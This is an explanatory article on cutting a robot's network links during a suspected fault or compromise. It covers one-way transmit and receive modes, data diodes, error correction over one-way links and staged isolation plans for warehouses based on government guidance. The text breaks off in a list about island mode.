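# Isolating a Robot's Network During an Incident: One-Way Links and the Limits of Containment

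## A robot's channels and what isolating them means

Network isolation means cutting some or all of the links through which a machine exchanges data with people, other machines and remote servers. Security teams have long taken office computers off the network when they show signs of an intruder, before investigating further. Robots in warehouses, streets and homes now have the same kinds of links, so their operators can also isolate them when they misbehave. Operators can block a single service such as software updates, restrict a link to one-way data flow, or disconnect the robot completely.

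Deciding whether to isolate a robot is harder than deciding whether to isolate a laptop. A robot can injure someone even when it is disconnected from the network, and some robots need their connection to stop safely. An operator can make things worse by cutting the wrong link or by mistiming the cut.

### What passes in and out of a robot

A channel is any path by which data enters or leaves a robot, and a robot usually has many. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a G1 humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree and found a status reporter, an update service, a voice and chat service, a video link and a Bluetooth service all running at once.

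Operator commands are the most obvious traffic. In a warehouse they usually come from fleet control, a central program that assigns jobs and keeps the robots out of each other's way. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), better known as VDA 5050, sets out a common format. It is a voluntary specification from the German car industry's association. Fleet control sends an order as a route, a list of points (nodes) and the stretches between them. It releases only the first part for driving, and the robot must stop at the last released node unless fleet control has released more by then. Fleet control can also send instructions to carry out immediately, such as a pause or a cancellation.

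Telemetry, the status and sensor data that a machine reports to its operator or manufacturer, flows the other way. A VDA 5050 robot sends a status message whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The message covers the robot's load, battery, errors and progress along the route, and its position if available. The G1 sent a report to its manufacturer's servers every 300 seconds, listing the voltage of each battery cell, the position and temperature of the joint motors, the tilt of the body and the running programs. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the owner about these reports.

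Some robots also send speech or images to an AI model on a remote server and act on the answer. The G1's chat program, for example, kept its own connection to an outside server. Time-critical processing tends to run on the robot itself. Trend Micro's *Agentic Edge AI*, an overview from a security company, places perception, decisions and movement on the device's own processors and describes the cloud as optional help with heavy computation, training and fleet coordination. Cutting the cloud link may therefore leave such a robot unable to converse but still able to walk.

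Over-the-air updates, new software that a manufacturer sends wirelessly, are probably the most powerful inbound channel because they can replace the program that handles all the others. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names update channels, along with credentials and cloud services, as likely targets for attackers. Updates are also hard to separate from other traffic. On the G1, the update service and the status reporter used the same two servers and port, so an owner who blocks those addresses to stop the telemetry also blocks any security fixes.

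Robots in a fleet also need information about each other. Under VDA 5050, this information passes through fleet control. A robot that plans its own path reports it to fleet control and requests clearance before entering certain zones. Other designs let robots exchange messages directly, which gives an intruder a possible route from one robot to the next.

Several channels work without an internet connection. Bluetooth and other short-range radio link a robot to a phone or a handheld controller. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), another study of the G1, lists Bluetooth and Wi-Fi links for control from a phone app. A technician's cable or a memory stick can carry new software in or recorded data out without any radio.

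The emergency stop is also a channel. It may be a button on the body, a wired switch or a wireless signal, and the type matters when someone cuts the robot's links. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, has both a button and a networked stop. The button is at the rear of the body and cuts power to the motors, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, a guide for Spot users. For the networked stop, Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes a system in which one or more registered controllers, such as the operator's tablet, must keep checking in with the robot. If any of them misses a check-in, or checks in but refuses permission to operate, the robot turns off motor power. Cutting Spot's network therefore has the same effect as a stop command. If a robot has a wireless stop but no timer that detects missed check-ins (a watchdog timer), cutting the network disables the stop without triggering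 it.

### Fault or compromise

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide, defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that unlawfully endangers information or an information system, or that breaks security rules. Robot operators need a wider definition, because the first sign of trouble is often just a machine behaving oddly. For them, an incident is a suspected fault (something broke) or a suspected compromise (someone else has gained control) that calls for a response.

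Containment means keeping an incident from spreading or worsening while its cause is still unknown. Isolation is one way to do this, in which the operator cuts some or all of a system's channels while the system keeps running by itself or stops. A safe state is a condition in which a machine poses an acceptably low risk, such as being parked, seated or powered down. A robot can be isolated without being in a safe state, for example if it is offline but still driving. It can also be in a safe state without being isolated, for example if it is parked but still streaming video to a stranger.

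A fault and a compromise can look identical from the outside. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, that a lidar, the laser sensor many robots use to measure distance, can misread a scene because of an attacker's laser pulse or an unlucky reflection. Giaretta and Loutfi (2024) imagine a subtler case in *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots*, where an attacker slows the updates from a walking robot's gyroscope just enough to make the robot lose its balance. The owner might well conclude that a part had worn out.

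If the robot has a fault, the operator wants to keep the link, because it carries the diagnosis, the stop command and perhaps the repair. But an intruder's commands travel over the same link, so the operator wants to cut it if someone has broken into the robot.

Finding out whether a stoppage is a fault or an attack can take months. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December 2025, an attack on the industrial controllers at a Polish heat-and-power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, shut down a steam turbine. Maintenance was under way, and the company first blamed an error by the contractor's engineers. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national response teams, traced the stoppage to an intruder who had entered through a controller with a built-in cellular modem. Staff began recovery at about 7:30, but the intruder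 stayed active in the plant's network until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups, which would have been a reasonable repair for a fault. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, and the analysis took more than three months.

People have mistaken attacks for equipment faults before. In a case study of the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia, CyOTE (2025), a programme at Idaho National Laboratory in the US, describes how the contractor that had installed the controls investigated a series of faults and found that an insider's intrusions, not failing equipment, had caused many of them. By March 2000, a disgruntled former engineer of the contractor had caused a large spill. Control Global's *Misguided response to the Norwegian Dam and Oldsmar “cyberattacks”* (2025) argues that security specialists and regulators make the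 opposite mistake, jumping to conclusions and taking accidents for attacks.

Waiting to be certain of the cause is also risky. Nelson and colleagues note that anomalies may have benign or malicious causes, and they warn that deliberately delaying containment to watch an attacker gives the attacker time to gain more access or reach other systems. The operator of a moving robot may have only seconds to act. The operator therefore needs a first response that works tolerably well whether the cause is benign or malicious, and such a response is harder to find for robots than for computers.

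### How a robot differs from an office computer

A laptop disconnected from the network is harmless to the people around it. The intruder loses contact, data stops leaking, and the owner loses work. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, contrasts ordinary office equipment with robots, which combine cameras, microphones, radios and cloud links with physical movement in one machine. Isolation deals with most of these, but it does not stop the robot from moving.

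A disconnected robot still has motors and momentum. Feng and colleagues write that a perception model that is harmless on a computer can be hazardous once it is connected to motors, and that physical dynamics can amplify an error before anyone corrects it. The severity depends on which part has gone wrong. In Giaretta and Loutfi's thought experiments, an attacker who switches off a wheeled robot's arm only stops it from picking up a cube. Tampering with the wheel controllers can cause a collision, and tampering with a humanoid's gyroscope can make it fall even when it is standing still.

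The robot may also still have a planner, the software that chooses its next actions. According to Trend Micro, an advantage of on-board processing is that a robot can keep working with a poor or absent connection. This helps in normal use, but during an incident it means that cutting the connection may not interrupt the task.

Isolating a robot can prevent operators from stopping it remotely. Unlike a laptop on a desk, a robot may be at the far end of a building or too dangerous to approach, so a remote command may be the only quick way to halt it. Isolation can also make the robot much less useful. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that only complete network isolation can guarantee that no data leaves a G1, and that this severely limits what the robot can do.

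### The four communication states

An operator can let data flow both into and out of a robot or choose one of three restricted states, which are named from the robot's point of view. In transmit-only mode the robot can send data but not receive it, and in receive-only mode it can receive data but not send it. In full isolation, no data passes in either direction on any channel. An operator can set up the one-way modes in software or enforce them with a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction.

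| State | Can the operator see it? | Can the operator stop it remotely? | Can an intruder command it? | Can data leak out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | Yes | Yes, if the robot still responds | Yes | Yes |
| Transmit-only | Yes, if the telemetry is accurate | No | No new commands | Yes |
| Receive-only | Only in person or by separate cameras | Perhaps, but with no confirmation | Yes, without seeing the result | No |
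| Full isolation | Only in person or by separate cameras | No | No new commands | No |

These answers hold only if the operator has isolated every channel. A robot with its Wi-Fi off and its Bluetooth on can still exchange data with anyone within range. Blocking new commands also doesn't stop code that an intruder planted earlier.

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a pallet under VDA 5050 leaves its route and keeps driving. The specification requires a robot that strays outside its permitted corridor to stop and report a critical error, and one that has lost track of its position to stop until a person intervenes. This robot does neither, perhaps because a sensor is giving it a wrong position, fleet control has sent it a bad order, or someone has taken it over.

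With the link open both ways, the operator can follow the robot on a map, though possibly with gaps. Up to 30 seconds may pass between status messages if nothing triggers one sooner, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, covers 45 metres in that time. VDA 5050 allows a faster position feed as an option. The operator can also send a cancellation. A robot that navigates freely should then stop as soon as possible, while one that follows fixed lines may continue to the next feasible node. But VDA considers cancellation unreliable because wireless messages get lost. An intruder who has stolen fleet control's credentials can also send orders.

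Suppose the operator blocks all inbound traffic and leaves the robot in transmit-only mode. Status messages still arrive, so the operator can clear people and other robots out of the way, but nobody can send a cancellation. Whether blocking inbound traffic helps depends on the source of the problem. If the robot was correctly following bad or forged orders, it receives no further released nodes and stops at the last one it has. If the problem is inside the robot, it may keep going while the operator monitors its status.

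Receive-only mode suits this incident badly. A cancellation may get through, but the robot can't confirm it, and fleet control no longer gets the information it needs to decide which aisles to close. An intruder can still send commands, though without seeing their effect. The operator gains secrecy, because camera images and floor maps stay on the robot. That could be worthwhile where a leak is the main fear and someone is standing within sight of the robot.

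Full isolation shuts out the intruder and stops the leak. The server that relays messages between the robots and fleet control sends a notice that the connection has broken, but fleet control then has only the robot's last reported position. Under VDA 5050, a disconnected robot keeps its order and drives on to the last released node. If fleet control had released three more nodes before the cut, even a healthy robot would drive to the third. A robot with a bad sensor or planted code may not stop there either. Whether it brakes for a person in the aisle depends on its own obstacle sensors and safety circuits, which VDA 5050 does not cover. Someone may have to walk up to it and press the emergency stop button.

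## Data diodes and the two one-way modes

To put a robot in transmit-only or receive-only mode, an operator must block data in one direction and allow it in the other. A firewall rule does this in software, while a data diode does it in hardware, so even an intruder who controls the computers on both sides of the diode can't reverse the flow. Diodes come from defence networks and nuclear plants, where the equipment stays in one place, and they are harder to fit to a machine that moves around and communicates by radio.

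### How an optical diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two strands of glass. Each device transmits through a light source on one strand and receives through a light sensor on the other. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), written at Australia's defence research organisation, describes the essential part of a diode as a missing cable. The builder connects the sender's light source to the receiver's sensor and leaves out the return fibre, so no light can travel from the receiver back to the sender.

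One practical problem is that standard network equipment won't transmit unless it detects incoming light, because darkness normally means a broken cable. Stevens added a third device solely to shine a steady signal at the sender. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, instead used a passive splitter, which divides the sender's light between the receiver and the sender's own sensor. They then covered the receiver's light source with electrical tape.

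Unlike a data diode, a firewall has hardware that works in both directions, and a program decides which packets to drop. An administrator can get the rules wrong, and an intruder who finds a flaw in the program can rewrite them. Chan and Zhou (2022), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, a study of old industrial control systems, describe the difference as one between physical law and digital logic. Many diodes contain no firmware, so there is nothing to patch or misconfigure. According to Stevens, an inspector only needs to confirm that no fibre runs back and that nobody has swapped the receiving sensor for a part that can also transmit. The remaining weakness is physical access, since anyone who can reach the diode can run a cable around it.

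Armed forces mostly use diodes to let data into a secret network without letting any out. Industrial plants usually install them in the opposite direction, so that measurements can leave the plant but commands can't enter. In the terms used for robots, the secret network is receive-only and the plant is transmit-only.

### Protocols that expect an answer

Most internet traffic uses TCP, which opens a connection with three messages: a request, an acceptance and a confirmation. The receiver then acknowledges the data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. Across a diode, the first request never gets an answer, so the sender never starts sending the data. Some lower-level steps fail too. A computer normally asks the network for its neighbour's hardware address, but the reply can't come back through the diode, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand for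 some programs.

The usual remedy is to run a program on each side of the diode that imitates the missing end of the connection. In the arrangement that Chan and Zhou describe, the program on the sending side acts as the distant server. It completes the three-message exchange, acknowledges the data and passes the content through the diode. The program on the far side acts as the client, opens its own connection to the real destination and delivers the content. The diode itself can carry UDP, a simpler protocol that requires no reply. The sender's acknowledgements come from the program on its own side, so they prove only that the data reached the near side of the diode.

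The receiver can at least detect missing messages if the sender numbers them. Stevens's prototype did this, and a program on the receiving side listed the missing numbers. A person then had to take the list back to the sending side, because an electronic return path could have leaked secrets. The US Naval Research Laboratory had designed "data pumps" with a limited return channel for acknowledgements, but Stevens judged them much harder to evaluate for security.

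The effect of a lost message depends on its content. The next position report replaces a lost one within seconds, but if the robot reports an overheating motor only once and that message is lost, the operator may never find out. Repeating active errors in every status message avoids this problem.

### A diode from $70 of parts

Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. In spring 2025, Story and den Besten paid about $70 for the two copper-to-fibre converters and the splitter in their diode. They tested whether free software could move data through it reliably. For each setting, they sent 125 megabytes of random data 10,000 times, mostly between two small Linux PCs, and checked whether it arrived intact.

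The simplest program, netcat, has no protection against loss, and 93.89% of its transfers succeeded. Without error correction, UDPcast failed in 17% to 23% of transfers. With enough correction, it had no failures and took 3.98 seconds per transfer, or about 250 megabits a second. The fastest reliable program was lidi, from France's cybersecurity agency, at 1.61 seconds, or about 620 megabits a second. It needed repair data equal to half the original data, because 0.71% of transfers failed at the default of 2%. The researchers' own program, pydiode, sent everything twice. It had no failures and took 2.35 seconds, or about 425 megabits a second.

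Any of these speeds would carry a robot's telemetry and several video streams. There were no failures in 10,000 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. In separate tests, Mac minis repeatedly crashed, in some runs after 35 to 71 hours of continuous sending, which would matter for a link that has to run unattended.

In the detailed Linux tests, 99.99% of packet loss happened because the receiving program was too slow to empty its buffer, the memory that holds incoming packets. Sending more slowly did not always help. One version of the researchers' test program, which received and saved data in a single thread, completed 99.61% of transfers at full speed but only 32.62% at 500 megabits a second.

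Receive-only mode is probably harder to run reliably, because the receiver is the robot's computer, which may also be running perception and balance software. In transmit-only mode the receiver is the operator's computer, which can be a dedicated machine.

### Repairing losses without a resend

Forward error correction means sending extra data in advance so that the receiver can rebuild what gets lost. Suppose the sender puts the numbers 7 and 5 in separate packets and their sum, 12, in a third. If the 5 goes missing, the receiver subtracts 7 from 12 to recover it, so any two of the three packets are enough. More elaborate codes do the same with several repair packets.

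If a link loses 1% of packets, each independently of the others, a 20-packet message arrives complete with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Sending every packet twice doubles the traffic but reduces the chance of losing both copies of a packet to 1 in 10,000, so the whole message arrives with probability 0.9999²⁰, or about 99.8%.

Now suppose the sender adds four repair packets, which increases traffic by only 20%, and uses a code that can recover the message from any 20 of the 24 packets. The message fails only if five or more packets are lost. There are 42,504 ways to lose exactly five, each with a probability of 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁹. Multiplying these and adding the small chance of losing six or more gives roughly 4 failures in a million.

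Story and den Besten found that real losses tend to come in bursts. Suppose the link still loses 1% of packets on average, but in runs of ten, about one run every 1,000 packets.

| Method | Extra traffic | Failures with independent loss | Failures with bursts of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 18% | 2.9% |
| Four repair packets | 20% | About 4 in a million | 2.5% |
| Whole message sent twice | 100% | 0.2% | About 0.05% |

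An unprotected message is more likely to arrive intact when losses come in bursts, because they fall on fewer messages. But the four repair packets then rarely help, since a burst that hits the message usually destroys five or more of its packets. Sending the whole message twice works much better. The second copy of each packet follows 20 places behind the first, so a single burst of ten lost packets can't destroy both. If the sender instead repeated each packet immediately, one burst would destroy both copies.

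Pydiode sends data in groups of 100 packets and repeats each group, so it can survive a run of up to 100 lost packets. The longest run Story and den Besten saw in their Mac tests was 80. A sender can also keep the efficient repair code and spread its packets among other traffic.

Either kind of spacing adds delay, because the receiver may have to wait for the later packets. A second's delay is tolerable for a status report but not for a stop command. Since a stop command fits in one packet, the operator can repeat it instead. If each packet independently has a 1% chance of being lost, all three copies of a command will be lost once in a million attempts on average. But a single radio dropout could block three copies sent within a few milliseconds, so the operator should keep sending until someone sees the robot stop.

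### Choosing a direction

In transmit-only mode, the operator still receives the robot's telemetry but can't stop the robot remotely. Stevens pointed out that even the administrators of the receiving network can't break into the sending network through the diode. The same barrier prevents a robot's operator from sending it a repair.

The robot's reports may also be false. Chan and Zhou cite Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility while hiding its activity from the control station. An intruder inside a robot could likewise make it report that it is parked while it drives. A separate camera or a person nearby can catch this. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, advises government bodies to monitor the volume of data crossing a diode, because a sudden change may reveal malicious activity. For example, a robot that sends ten times its usual traffic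 may be leaking video.

Receive-only mode stops such leaks. *Defending Messaging Apps Against Spyware Using Data Diodes* (Story, 2026) proposes it for journalists and other targets of surveillance. A phone receives encrypted messages and passes them through a diode to a laptop, the only device that can decrypt them. A malicious attachment can still infect the laptop, but the spyware can't send anything back through the diode. Story also had to disable the laptop's radios, speakers and USB ports. Even then, spyware on the laptop could display a QR code containing stolen data and trick the owner into scanning it with the phone.

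An infected laptop that can't send data mostly endangers its own files, but a receive-only robot can still move on an intruder's commands. The robot can check a digital signature on each command without replying, which would block forged commands but not those from someone who has stolen the operator's key.

In receive-only mode, the remote stop also works only if it needs no reply. A stop command sent over ordinary TCP will fail, like any other TCP traffic. Operators would need to test this before an incident, because a stop button on a tablet looks the same whether or not its messages can get through.

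Transmit-only is usually the better choice for a robot that could hurt someone, as long as the robot stops by itself when commands stop arriving or someone can safely reach its stop button. Receive-only makes more sense when privacy is the main worry and the machine is weak and easy to reach, as with the robot vacuum whose owner blocked its outgoing data.

Some robots need commands too often for either one-way mode to work. For power grids with the same problem, Chan and Zhou propose checking commands instead of blocking them. A separate device listens to the local network and compares each command with an authenticated copy received over a secure link. If the two don't match, the device acts to cancel the command's effect. This keeps two-way control, but the protection depends on the checking device staying secure.

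### Two warnings from the NCSC

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries published advice on diodes in January 2026. Principle 5 of the NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* recommends outbound-only data flows wherever possible, with hardware enforcement for high-risk sites. According to the principle, diodes prevent a configuration mistake from restoring two-way traffic.

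The NCSC warns that a diode controls only the direction of data flow. A diode on a receive-only robot lets through malicious updates as well as genuine ones. A program behind the diode to clean up incoming data doesn't fully solve this, because hostile data can exploit flaws in that program. At a minimum, the NCSC would want hardware to check the structure of untrusted data before any software on the trusted side handles it.

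The NCSC also calls a pair of diodes, one in each direction, an "anti-pattern" (a design to avoid) when software on the trusted side processes the untrusted data and coordinates the two flows. Each diode works correctly, but together they form a two-way link, so an intruder can send an attack in through one and collect the results through the other. Chan and Zhou thought it highly uncertain whether a diode with a return channel would keep any advantage over a firewall.

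A robot operator might well want to send telemetry out through one diode and receive commands through the other, but a much narrower return path would be easier to defend. If a separate receiver can only open a relay to cut motor power, no software has to interpret incoming data. An attacker who abused the receiver could stop the robot but not steer it. This arrangement would suit a wheeled robot on a level floor better than one that falls over without power.

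Where richer commands have to get in, NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) recommends designing the whole path instead of relying on a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes this approach as a sequence of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves between zones. For a robot, that could mean checking who sent a command, then its format, and then whether the requested speed or destination is within safe limits.

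### Diodes on a robot with a radio

A Wi-Fi radio sends and receives through the same chip, so it has no separate return cable to remove. It also needs both directions to join a network and to receive acknowledgments for most of its transmissions. Stevens ruled out optical devices that use one interface for both directions, and by the same reasoning a Wi-Fi or cellular modem can't serve as a diode. The NCSC adds that a wireless network extends beyond the site's boundary, where an attacker may be able to intercept signals or inject traffic.

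A mobile robot can still have a true diode inside its body. The designer could put the radio on one small computer and the motor controls on another, with a one-way optical link between them. The control computer would send telemetry through the diode to the radio computer, which would communicate normally with the outside world. An intruder could then take over the radio computer and falsify the reports, but couldn't reach the motors through the diode. Every other channel into the control computer, including Bluetooth and the service port, would need the same one-way restriction.

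A diode blocks commands permanently, but most robots need them in normal use. A robot that patrols a fixed route might manage without them, but a warehouse robot that takes new orders all day could not. Its designer could fit a physical switch that replaces the normal two-way cable with the diode during an incident. Someone would have to walk up to the robot to use the switch, or the robot would need a remote switch that an intruder can't reach.

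A diode is easier to install at the edge of a fleet's network than on each robot. VDA 5050 messages travel over MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices. Story and den Besten provide a short program for carrying MQTT through a diode. The program copies every message on the protected network, sends the copies across and republishes them on the other side. A warehouse could use this to show its robots' status to head office or the manufacturer without letting either send anything back. The robots would remain exposed to each other and to anyone within radio range.

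Receive-only radios, such as GPS receivers, are common. A stop receiver could also be built without a transmitter. The receiver itself then couldn't leak data, but an attacker could still send it false signals.

Most operators will have only a software rule, and its value depends on where it runs. A rule on the robot is weak against an intruder who controls the robot, because the intruder can delete the rule. Even hardware that looks one-way can depend on software. *Grokya* (2016), a privacy framework for connected devices, describes a prototype that joined two small computers with a single wire running from one to the other. It passed its early tests, but software on the two computers could have swapped the roles of their pins and sent data backwards along the wire. The final version added a separate chip to keep data moving in one direction.

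A rule on a separate router or access point is stronger, because the intruder has to break into a second device to change it. But the rule covers only traffic that passes through that device, so a robot with its own cellular modem can bypass it.

Many firewalls block incoming connections but allow replies on connections that the protected device opened, so a robot that contacts a server and waits for instructions will keep receiving them even under a rule labelled "outbound only". Dropping every incoming packet stops the instructions, but it also breaks TCP. The telemetry then stops too, unless the robot sends it over UDP or the operator has set up a program to imitate the TCP replies.

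If a fault caused the incident, a well-tested software rule may work about as well as a diode, because nobody is trying to get around it. The operator can also lift the rule in seconds to send a stop or a repair. A diode is much more useful against a skilled intruder, partly because operators can leave it open for telemetry while they cut every other link to a site.

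## Isolation plans for industrial systems

An operator who wants to keep a diode open and cut every other link must know what those links are, and someone must have the authority to cut them. In 2026, government agencies published two documents on how to settle both points before an incident. The UK's NCSC led the first, the January advice on connectivity, whose eighth and last principle is to have an isolation plan. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the second, *CI Fortify – Advice for isolating vital systems*, on 28 July with the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) and other partners.

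Both documents deal with operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies wrote them for plants and utilities, whose machines mostly stay in one place. Operators of mobile robots can use much of the planning method, but they need extra steps for the robots themselves.

The agencies worry most about intruders who enter a network quietly and wait for a crisis before doing damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, which announced the July document, adds that geopolitical instability and emerging technologies, including advanced AI, are making attackers more capable and determined.

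### Three ways to cut off a site

The simplest of the NCSC's three isolation strategies is to remove all of a site's external connections by unplugging them or changing network rules. If staff rely on rules, the device that enforces them must be secure and up to date. This strategy is often the only choice on a flat network, where every device can reach every other. Robots on such a network can still exchange data with each other after the outside links are cut, so an intruder can still spread from one compromised device to others, which is called lateral movement.

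With better internal controls, an operator can cut off a single service or supplier. The NCSC gives the example of a supplier with remote access that turns out to be compromised. If the operator opens such access only when someone needs it, staff can withdraw that supplier's access, leave the others connected and restore the link later. A warehouse could suspend the robot maker's remote support and keep taking orders. The robot's design can make it harder to cut off one service alone, though. Unitree's G1, for example, uses the same servers for updates and telemetry, so blocking them stops both.

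The third strategy is to cut off the site but leave hardware-enforced one-way flows running. A site that already sends telemetry and logs out through a diode can keep that link and remain visible from outside. The NCSC suggests checking during isolation that the values stay within their expected range. For robots, such a check would catch two position reports that imply a speed of 40 metres a second, but not a moving robot that reports being parked, because "parked" is an expected value.

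Companies with several sites also need a plan for isolating all of them at once, in case an intruder compromises a component that the sites share. The NCSC allows exemptions for data flows whose loss would create unsafe conditions, with diodes or similar controls protecting them. A robot's remote stop seems an obvious candidate for an exemption, but it would need its own narrow inbound path alongside the telemetry diode.

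### From an inventory to a tested plan

The Australian Signals Directorate sets out a path in six parts:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify the customers who depend on it most, and set a delivery target for them, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day.
3. Group systems by how critical they are and how exposed they are to attack.
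4. Map every connection to the vital systems and find the points where staff could cut it.
5. Build the isolation points.
6. Write a plan and test it.

Suppose a warehouse normally ships 5,000 orders a day, of which 400 are urgent hospital supplies. While isolated, it might aim to ship only those 400. That could require a dozen of its 60 robots, plus fleet control, the chargers and the Wi-Fi, but not the sales forecasting software. The operator then has far fewer systems to keep running without outside help.

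For each connection, the directorate wants a record of the owner, the supplier, the type of data, emergency contacts and how long the business can do without the connection. The NCSC warns that a radio link may be part of the network's edge even if it is missing from the network diagram, and robots add many such links. The intruder at the Polish heat plant got in through a controller with a built-in cellular modem, and a robot with its own modem could give an intruder the same way in. The NCSC also advises asking, before adding any connection, whether it will make the system rely on an outside service and so harder to isolate, and for robots the best time to ask is before buying them.

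The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) had already set operators a target of being able to disconnect vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison, a senior ASD official, said a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt, so the target forces it to plan properly. CISA has a similar but looser goal, which SecurityWeek reports as weeks or even months. Both figures are planning targets, not forecasts of how long an attack will last.

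The Australian Signals Directorate isn't a regulator and can't enforce its target. Its *CI Fortify* states in a disclaimer that "must" refers to best practice and that operators should look up their legal duties separately.

Without a plan, an operator may have to shut down equipment that still works. In 2021, after a breach of its office network, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the US, all 8,850 kilometres of it, as a precaution. A week of fuel shortages followed on the US east coast. The Australian Signals Directorate cites the shutdown as evidence that office and control systems depend on each other. Improvised isolation sometimes works. According to iTnews, Ukrainian engineers isolated substations by hand during Russia's attacks on the grid in 2015 and 2016. This was possible because people knew how to run the equipment manually, which is less likely in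 a warehouse designed around robots.

The July guidance recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or a few may not reveal every dependency. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan, since the file may be on a server that nobody can reach.

### The five steps in a robot warehouse

Operators can isolate a site in stages as a threat grows. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a fictional electricity transmission company that restricts its own staff first and cuts its most important outside links last, an order that also works for a warehouse.

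| Step | What the operator cuts | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for remote workers | Engineers at home and the robot maker's support staff can't diagnose or reset robots |
| 2 | Remote access from elsewhere on the site | Supervisors can't open fleet control from their desks and must go to a console on the robot network |
| 3 | All links between office systems and the robot network | Automatic orders, stock updates, cloud AI services and software updates |
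| 4 | Lower-priority links to other operational systems | Conveyors and packing machines no longer coordinate with the robots, so people do the handovers |
| 5 | Every remaining link to the outside | The last protected links, such as lifts, automatic doors and a networked fire alarm that clears robots from the exits |

The first two steps don't change how any robot behaves, so the operator can take them on fairly weak evidence. They are inconvenient mainly at night, when the only person who understands a fault may be at home.

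The third step disrupts work much more. Robots finish the jobs that fleet control already has, and then someone has to enter new ones by hand. If the warehouse normally handles 300 orders an hour and each takes a minute to type, it needs five clerks working without a pause. With two clerks, it can handle 120 an hour. The hospital warehouse could easily enter its 400 urgent orders this way, but not all 5,000.

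The fifth step may create a safety problem. If the fire alarm signals the robots over a network link that staff have cut, someone has to stop the robots by hand during a fire. A wired relay that can only signal "clear the exits" would be better, and the operator could leave it connected throughout the incident.

The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to define the trigger for each step in advance and write it into the incident response plan. For a warehouse, news that someone has stolen the robot maker's passwords could trigger the first step, and an intruder in the office network could trigger the third. Managers should also agree on who can order each step overnight, because cutting off the order system costs money and junior staff may hesitate to do it.

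The five steps suit a threat that builds up over hours or days, but a robot driving at people gives the operator only seconds, so it needs a different kind of trigger. In *OT Containment Strategies*, a set of teaching notes written with AI assistance, Niedermaier (2026) puts safety before containment. If there is an immediate safety risk, staff shut the process down safely. Otherwise, they isolate at once if the attack is spreading, and monitor and plan if it is not. He also warns against stopping a suspect industrial controller before assessing the effect, because even altered software may be keeping the process safe. The same caution applies to a robot that would fall over without its controller.

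Even after all five steps, the robots can still communicate with fleet control. In the electricity example, the last step isolates the control centre and the substation equipment as a unit. In a warehouse, that unit includes fleet control, the Wi-Fi and every robot. Isolating it is useful if the intruder is outside, but if they have already taken over fleet control, planted code can keep sending orders to the robots.

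A robot operator therefore needs a sixth step, which is to cut off one or all of its robots from fleet control. Some systems can move a suspect device to a separate network segment automatically. But a robot that follows VDA 5050 keeps driving to its last released node after losing contact, so if it still responds to commands, staff should send a stop command before they cut the link.

### Separate equipment or software settings

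Many warehouses serve office laptops and robots from the same Wi-Fi access points, under two network names. Behind the access points, network switches keep the traffic apart by dividing one physical network into several virtual local area networks (VLANs). An administrator can change the VLAN settings to disconnect the robots from the office without unplugging any cables.

The Australian Signals Directorate considers VLANs and similar administrative controls "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from the rest. Operators may use them as an interim measure but should not depend on them long term. An intruder who gains control of the switches can undo the settings, so operators who use VLANs for isolation must also protect the system that manages the switches. The directorate recommends giving that system its own network connections and dedicated workstations. It is equally cautious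 about software that configures a whole network from one place, because an attacker could exploit a mismatch between the policy the software displays and the actual settings on the devices.

The directorate distinguishes physical separation (having independent equipment) from isolation (being able to disconnect and keep operating). Robots with their own switches, access points and servers are physically separate from the office, but they can't operate in isolation if their route planner runs in the cloud. Separation also covers supporting equipment, so nobody should be able to switch off the robots' backup power from the office network.

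CISA also regards physical isolation as the most effective way to reduce risk and the alternatives as temporary. The NCSC is a little more permissive, accepting a change of network rules as a way to isolate a site if the equipment is trustworthy. In an incident, an operator can first change the rules, which takes effect in seconds, and then have someone unplug the cable at the cabinet.

Separate networks are expensive to build, and Hutchison told iTnews that operators would need to invest. A warehouse would have to buy a second set of access points and switches. Even then, the robots' Wi-Fi would share the airwaves with the office's, so a jammer could disrupt both.

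### Island mode

Engineers call a control system's ability to cut itself off from all outside communication "island mode". The term appears in IEC 62443-3-3, an international security standard for industrial control systems that dates from 2013. The standard divides a plant into zones with similar security needs and requires the control system to monitor and control the traffic at their boundaries. Three enhancements build on this:

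- The boundary blocks all traffic by default and lets through only what the operator has approved.
- The control system can enter island mode.
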